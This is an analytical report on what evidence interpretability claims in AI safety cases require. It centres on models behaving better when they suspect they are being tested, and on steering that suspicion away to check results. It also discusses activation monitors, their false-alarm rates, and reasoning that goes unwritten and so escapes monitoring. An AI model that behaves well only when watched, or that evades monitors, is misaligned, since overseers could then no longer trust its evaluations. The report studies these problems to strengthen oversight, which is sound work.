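The most important use of interventions in these cards is to check an assumption behind every behavioural test, that the model is not behaving well because it suspects it is being tested. If it is, the results will overstate how well it behaves. Anthropic therefore suppresses the internal representations associated with that suspicion and reruns the tests. The June card reports this experiment under the reliability of the assessment, separately from what Anthropic calls the primary behavioural evidence.

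*Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's card, quotes the finding that inhibition led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Inhibition had limited effects on the other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might go along with misuse more often in deployment than in its tests.

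Anthropic's other explanation is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the suspicion would also help it in real conversations, and removing it would make the model look worse than it is. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be very hard to test. One approach would be to find real or highly realistic misuse attempts and measure whether the same representation is active.

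The measured effect may also be too large or too small. It may be too large because inhibition can disrupt the model in ways that have nothing to do with tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model cooperates with misuse in 2% of scenarios, in 5% with the representation inhibited, and in 4% after an equally large change along an unrelated direction. Only one of the three extra percentage points would then be specific to the suspicion of being tested. The effect may be too small because inhibition can leave some of that suspicion in place. Mowshowitz notes that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated but, at least in some versions of the experiment, had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If much of the suspicion survives the intervention, a small rise in misbehaviour does not show that suspicion hardly matters.

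The technology site allthings.how reports that the same kind of suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in the next model, Opus 4.7, than in earlier models. So the assumption that models behave the same way when they do not suspect a test needs to be checked for each release.

### What moves the risk ratings

The main safety claims still rest on behavioural evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

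That is a worse rating than Mythos 5 received in June, when Anthropic called the risk very low. Anthropic made the change in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating changed because of what models had done outside the planned tests, not because of a new finding about their internals.

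Anthropic mentions outside testing in its announcement of Opus 5.5, but that testing lends little support to the alignment claims. METR (2026) tested how much the model might speed up AI research and states that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for the models Anthropic released in November. He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low, but describes such judgements as ultimately "a function of vibes", made after the company has gathered a lot of data.

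Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark.

The evidence behind four of Anthropic's claims is of quite different kinds:

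| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 has the best results so far on the alignment audit | Conduct in simulated scenarios | Behavioural test |
| Mythos 5 is aware that some of its actions are transgressive | Readings of internal activations | Proxy score, if the claim is that awareness affects its actions |
| Grader awareness changes how Mythos 5 presents its coding work | Steering against that awareness | Intervention |
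| Opus 4.6 may assist misuse more in real use than in tests | Inhibiting the suspicion of a test, then rerunning the audit | Intervention, measured by a behavioural test |

None of the four says that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has also developed a way to read activations without choosing a list of features first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

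This reward does not require the description to be true. Suppose the first model outputs "the user is a nurse" whenever an activation concerns medicine. The second model could learn to treat the phrase as a sign of medicine and rebuild the activation well, even if the user is a plumber. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, though they found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

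They used the method in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, where it found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so. They then checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. This is good evidence that the descriptions help investigators find a planted problem, but the benchmark does not measure how often investigators would miss an unplanned one.

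Anthropic also wants to use activations to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Any such monitor is hard to rely on alone when misbehaviour is rare. If a monitor caught 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts, then among a million transcripts, 100 of them bad, it would miss ten bad ones and raise about 1,090 alerts, only 90 of them real.

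In the same update, Anthropic's interpretability team shifts from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

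Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Neel Nanda says Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the cases that influenced him. The team also warned that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents in complex environments, which were the conditions of the July break-in.

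The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about all kinds of monitoring. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's update, says that many of the techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

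## Set the evidence a safety case should demand

Developers' claims about the insides of their models differ in strength and can fail in different ways, so the evidence a reviewer asks for should depend on what the claim asserts. Requiring interventions for every claim would delay monitors that only have to detect something. But if a detection score were always enough, reviewers would approve causal claims that nobody has tested.

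### Five kinds of claim

| What the claim asserts | Least evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A signal predicts a behaviour | Hit and false-alarm rates on new examples, with the behaviour about as rare as in real use | The model may not use the signal |
| A component drives the behaviour | A checked intervention on fresh prompts, with a larger effect than matched controls | Other components may do the same job, or the component's label may be wrong |
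| A set of components accounts for the behaviour | Two joint tests, one keeping only the set and one removing only the set, compared with random sets of the same make-up | A different set may do equally well |
| Nothing else drives the behaviour | An upper bound on the effects the search could have missed, and a second search for backups with the known set removed | The bound covers only the components and prompts that the researchers searched |
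| The result holds in deployment | The same test on the final model, with inputs unlike the original ones, some of them from people trying to defeat it | Use may change after release |

One sentence often combines several of these claims. A developer who writes "We found the deception circuit and removed it" is claiming that a set of components accounts for deception and that nothing else drives it. If the developer is about to release the model, the sentence also implies that both will hold in deployment, so the developer needs all the evidence for those three claims. A developer using a monitor only to flag transcripts needs much less evidence, just the monitor's detection record and a test under deployment conditions.

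The tests in the table come from published research, but the sorting into five kinds, the minimum for each and the rule about compound claims are this report's proposals, not an established standard. The table omits numerical thresholds, such as the largest effect a test may miss, because they depend on the harm at stake.

### Matching the claim to the level of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, from association to intervention to counterfactual. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not make an interpretability claim at a higher level than its evidence supports. They use refusal as their worked example.

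- **Association:** Do the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses? If so, one may say that refusal can be read from that layer.
- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, one may say that it does under the tested conditions. One may not yet call this *the* refusal mechanism, or expect the result to hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).
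- **Counterfactual:** On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse?

Probes with high accuracy are often useless for steering, and a circuit that matters on the test prompts may not matter on others. In both cases, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Between 47% and 54% had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed, depending on how one treats conventional phrases like "the circuit". These figures are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.5 did the main rating with some human oversight, and when the same model rated the claims again from a single fixed prompt, the share fell to 42%. The figures also depend heavily on how the word "encodes" is rated. The rating guide places it at the highest level of claim,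 while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. They warn against taking the result as a sign that the underlying findings are wrong. It is still a concern for safety cases, because an executive or regulator who reads "the model encodes deception" won't have the rating guide to consult.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims exceptionally hard to establish. I think this is less of a problem for networks than for most sciences.

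An experimenter can run the same prompt twice with the same random seed, once with a component ablated and once without. Comparing the outputs shows what removing the component would have done to that output, provided the experimenter states what else stayed fixed. It doesn't show what removing the model's *intention to deceive* would have done, because that depends on whether the component is labeled correctly. The table therefore has no separate row for counterfactuals.

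### Stating the assumptions

An intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to list them. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where an effect is "identified" if the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible answer. For activation patching they give three assumptions:

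1. The tested components cover all the causal pathways.
2. Patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
3. The metric captures the behaviour in question.

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small breaks the second assumption, because its backup heads take over when the main ones go.

Lin and Liu would require a paper's abstract to state whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. Researchers would have to test each core assumption, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also have to discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

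To show that this isn't already normal practice, Lin and Liu audited 30 papers. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, and 19 to 26 of them, depending on the coding rule, offered a score such as faithfulness in place of the assumptions. The absence of dedicated sections is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and other metadata, which wouldn't show whether a paper had one. A smaller audit of ten papers covered the main texts and also found no such section, although six papers discussed their assumptions in part. That sample was hand-picked, and only one person coded it. The proposal doesn't depend on how common the fault is, though.

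*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper then showed that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. If this can happen in networks that small, a safety case shouldn't rest on one team's explanation of a much larger model. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where replications, failed replications and criticisms stay attached to a result after publication. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

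A requirement to make predictions in advance is harder to satisfy with stock phrases. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism, register it before anyone generates the test data, and test it blind on models they haven't yet examined. They would then run controlled interventions at several strengths, followed by tests on unfamiliar inputs. A developer could adopt the registration step with little effort by writing down, before an ablation, which result would make it withdraw the claim.

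### Why one good score is not enough

In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating interpretability results along five dimensions. Attribution scores should match intervention effects. An explanation should cover most of the behaviour, survive changes such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt, and identify components that are necessary, sufficient and specific. People should also be able to use it, for example to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

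Their measure of specificity is

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where $s(S,B)$ is the average effect of intervening on the components $S$ on the target behaviour $B$, and the sum runs over the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablation changes the target by 0.6 and each of two controls by 0.1. Specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With four more controls that also change by 0.1, it drops to 0.5, although the ablation is exactly the same. A safety case should therefore choose its control behaviours in advance and report each effect separately.

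Averages cause a similar problem. An average effect of 0.6 could mean 0.6 on every prompt, or 1.2 on half of them and nothing on the rest. If the claim is that a safeguard works, the prompts with no effect are the ones to look at. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the intervention has at least some minimum effect.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, sorts the possible weaknesses differently:

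| Type of validity | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|
| Construct | Is the supposed mechanism well defined, and could a test refute it? |
| Internal | Did the component cause the effect? |
| External | Does the result hold beyond the original setting? |
| Measurement | Would the instruments give the same answer again? |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the story told about the mechanism? |

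Mechanistic Validity treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest type of validity. Its *Design Principles* rule out a single summary score because two circuits with the same score can have different weaknesses. Its *Case Study* applies the framework to the name-completion circuit, which it calls the most thoroughly analysed in the field, and rates the circuit's internal validity "causally suggestive" and its external validity "weak". A developer who wants to make claims about deployment should expect to do more work than went into analysing that circuit, and to do it on a much larger model.

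The framework requires behavioural evidence from other architectures for claims about what problem a mechanism solves. This part of the framework doesn't suit a safety case, because a developer that plans to release one model doesn't need to know whether a different architecture solves the problem in the same way. Tests on the final version of its own model matter more.

### A causal feature can have the wrong label

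Suppose ablating a latent makes a model cooperate with misuse more often in safety tests, and researchers label the latent "recognises a test". The latent might instead respond to stilted writing, which is common in test scenarios. The ablation result would be the same under either label.

Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem. A label depends on the contrast set, meaning the examples that researchers used to tell the concept from its absence. If the honest texts in the set are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. More examples of the same kind won't help. Researchers need examples in which the two properties come apart:

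| Prompt | Activation if the latent tracks tests | Activation if it tracks stilted writing |
|---|---|---|
| Stilted, and a test | High | High |
| Natural, and openly described as a test | High | Low |
| Stilted, but a real request | Low | High |
| Natural, and a real request | Low | Low |

A study that compares only stilted tests with natural requests cannot distinguish the labels, however many prompts it uses. The natural test has to be openly described as a test, because otherwise the model might not recognise it as one, and low activation would then fit both labels.

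Interventions can also check the latent's label. If the latent represents the model's recognition that it is being tested, inserting its usual test-time value into a real conversation should make the model behave as it does in tests generally, not just refuse more. Mechanistic Validity sets a useful minimum under *Interpretive Validity*: researchers should test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and report the finding as underdetermined if they can't reject these alternatives.

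Even with the right label, an ablation can't show where the model computes something. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* compares the problem to cutting a wire, which stops the signal although the wire computed nothing. Our latent might only carry a result that earlier layers computed. This matters little for blocking the signal, as long as no other path carries it, but it is a serious problem for a claim to have found where the model detects that it is being tested.

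Labels may also depend on the choice of sparse autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A latent labeled in one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in another.

How much a wrong label matters depends on how the safety case uses it. The claim "Ablating this latent raises cooperation with misuse by three percentage points" doesn't depend on the label. The label matters when a developer argues that, because the latent detects tests, the ablated model behaves as the real one will in deployment. If the latent instead helps the model detect harmful requests, the ablated model will look less safe than the deployed one. If it tracks only stilted writing, the ablated model may still detect the test by other means and so look safer than the deployed one.

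### Three arguments for a different standard

Some researchers would judge interpretability by its usefulness and set causal explanations aside. In the version from Nanda and others that Joshi and colleagues discuss, researchers choose a measurable task on which success would bring them closer to the real goal, then judge methods by how well they do on it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is little evidence about other settings unless it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes on SAE latents that failed when the inputs changed.

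For monitors, the pragmatic view is more convincing. Knowing why a probe works is one reason to expect it to keep working, but running it on changed inputs tests this directly, and the explanation may depend on assumptions that don't hold in deployment. But the detection record has to stay current. Barez and colleagues point out that these tools can fail silently, and that attackers and capable models may learn to avoid a known monitor. A developer who relies on a monitor should keep feeding it planted examples after release and count how many it misses.

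A stronger objection to the causal standards is the computing they require. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders, sparse replacements for a model's MLPs that make circuits easier to trace, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. They consider the method intractable for frontier models. But a developer who can't produce the evidence for a claim can make a narrower one, and Barez and colleagues suggest limiting it to what the researchers searched. For example, a developer would report finding no deception circuit among the tenth of the model's nodes and edges that scored highest for attribution, rather than declare that the model has none.

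That wording is honest but may offer little reassurance. Gradient scores can rank a saturated component last, as they did with E in the invented network, so the most important component could be in the other 90%. The developer should add a bound from a random sample of that 90%. If the search used an SAE or another replacement network, the claim should name it, because the replacement can lack a mechanism that the model has.

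The most cautious view is that interpretability evidence should not yet be decisive. Barez and colleagues advise against treating it as sufficient and want behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal verification alongside it. Cotra considers current safety claims too vague to verify and wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too.

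This caution is justified for claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent. A reviewer can check whether a safety case depends on such a claim by deleting it and asking whether the remaining evidence would still justify release. Evidence of danger should have to meet a lower standard, because a false alarm leads to delay and more testing, while false reassurance could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If a checked intervention shows that a model is hiding sabotage, the developer should stop, even if nobody yet knows which other components are involved.

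This asymmetry is also part of the synthesis, and it gives developers a reason not to look inside a model, because what they find can only count against releasing it. A reviewer who adopts the rule must therefore also require developers to look.

### Confidence in the whole case

A safety case can fail even if each part of it is probably right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a small fragment of an argument about cyber misuse. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed 99.3%, because

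$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

if the components are independent. At 90% each, overall confidence would be only 48%. Few interpretability results deserve 99.3%, so they make poor links in a chain of this kind.

They can be more useful as a second line of support. If two independent arguments for the same claim each have a 10% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve. For example, a monitor and an ablation study that use the same sparse autoencoder could both fail because the autoencoder is missing a latent.

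Barrett, Fox and colleagues found the probabilities hard to estimate but thought that trying could improve a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is more wary, warning that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes a written record of each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument), with its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. For instance, if a developer dismisses the worry that backup components might take over, the card would record the search that justified doing so. A reviewer could then reopen the question after further training.

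Outsiders may also notice concerns that the developer missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a review of Google DeepMind's public argument that its models are unable to scheme. In that single review, the reviewers raised new concerns that materially affected the scope of the safety case and its use in decisions.

Someone must then understand the case well enough to act on it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that documents written in a hurry, or by AI, can look coherent when no person understands them. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement saying that they understand the case well enough and listing what they don't understand. Tests would support the statement by checking whether the decision-maker can explain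 the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it.

The same method requires people to identify the case's "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the decision. Calling a latent "test recognition" may be true enough for choosing which evaluations to rerun but not for predicting behavior in deployment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unclear whether the tests can detect a lack of understanding.

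### A worked claim

Suppose a developer writes, "Ablating latent L removes the model's recognition that it is being tested." This claim and the numbers below are invented.

No one can test this claim until the developer specifies how to measure "recognition". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models and distinguished a model's internal representation of being evaluated, its statements about being evaluated, and the effect on its behaviour. It concluded that no single metric captures all three. If the developer measures recognition by L's activation, the claim is true by definition, because an ablated latent is always zero. If the developer counts how often the model mentions tests, the ablation may have stopped the mentions without stopping the recognition.

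For a safety case, the behavioural measure matters most. Say the model cooperates with 2% of misuse requests in test-like prompts and 8% in matched prompts that look real, a gap of 6 percentage points. After the ablation, several results are possible:

| Result | Test-like prompts | Real-looking prompts | Gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 2% | 8% | 6 points | |
| Gap closes | 8% | 8% | 0 | Consistent with removal |
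| Gap narrows | 5% | 8% | 3 points | Reduced, not removed |
| Both rise | 8% | 14% | 6 points | General loss of caution |

Cooperation in test-like prompts is 8% whether the gap closes or the model becomes less cautious everywhere, so a developer who reran only the tests could not tell which had happened.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 500 prompts of each kind and a measured gap of zero, the 95% interval extends about 3.4 points either side, so more than half of the original gap could remain. Narrowing it to 1 point either side takes about 5,700 prompts of each kind. If the developer decides beforehand that a gap of 1 point or less counts as removal, the evidence sorts as follows:

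| Part of the claim | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| L predicts recognition | L fires on openly described tests in any style and rarely on real requests | L follows the writing style instead | The developer tried only one style |
| L drives the difference in behaviour | Ablating L narrows the gap far more than ablating matched random latents | Random latents narrow it as much | Nobody has checked the hook or tried another replacement value |
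| L accounts for the difference | The whole interval for the remaining gap is within 1 point of zero, and inserting L into real-looking prompts restores the caution seen in tests | The whole interval is above 1 point, or inserting L has no effect | The interval includes values on both sides of 1 point |
| Nothing else carries recognition | With L ablated, a search for backups finds none, and the bound on missed effects is below the agreed limit | Another component turns out to maintain the difference | A probe can still detect tests, but nobody has tested whether the model uses that information |
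| The result holds in deployment | The final model gives the same result on new kinds of request | The gap returns | The developer tested only an earlier version |

A probe that can distinguish test-like prompts from real-looking ones does not disprove the claim, because the two kinds of prompt contain different words, and later layers may encode that difference without using it.

The developer can also use the prompt to check for leftover recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker highly sensitive to whether a scenario is framed as an evaluation. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's rate to near zero, while steering with vectors worked less well. So after ablating L, the developer could add a similar statement to the test-like prompts. If the model's behaviour then moves further towards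 its behaviour on real-looking prompts, the ablation probably left some recognition in place. The developer should add the statement to the real-looking prompts too, in case it makes the model more compliant in general. The wording matters, since telling the model it was deployed had a much weaker effect in that study, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

Suppose the developer runs these tests on 2,500 prompts of each kind, using a version of the model from before the last stage of training. Ablating L narrows the gap from 6 points to 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.9, while ablating matched random latents narrows it by only 0.2. These results support the claim that L drives the difference. They don't settle whether L accounts for all of it, because the interval includes values on both sides of 1 point. The final model also hasn't been tested. The developer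 could then write: "In a version from before final training, ablating L narrowed the gap in cooperation with misuse between test-like and real-looking prompts from 6 points to 1.5 (95% interval 0.1 to 2.9)." That would justify rerunning the safety tests with L ablated to see how far the original results might overstate the model's good behaviour, but not presenting the rerun as a test that the model failed to recognise as one.
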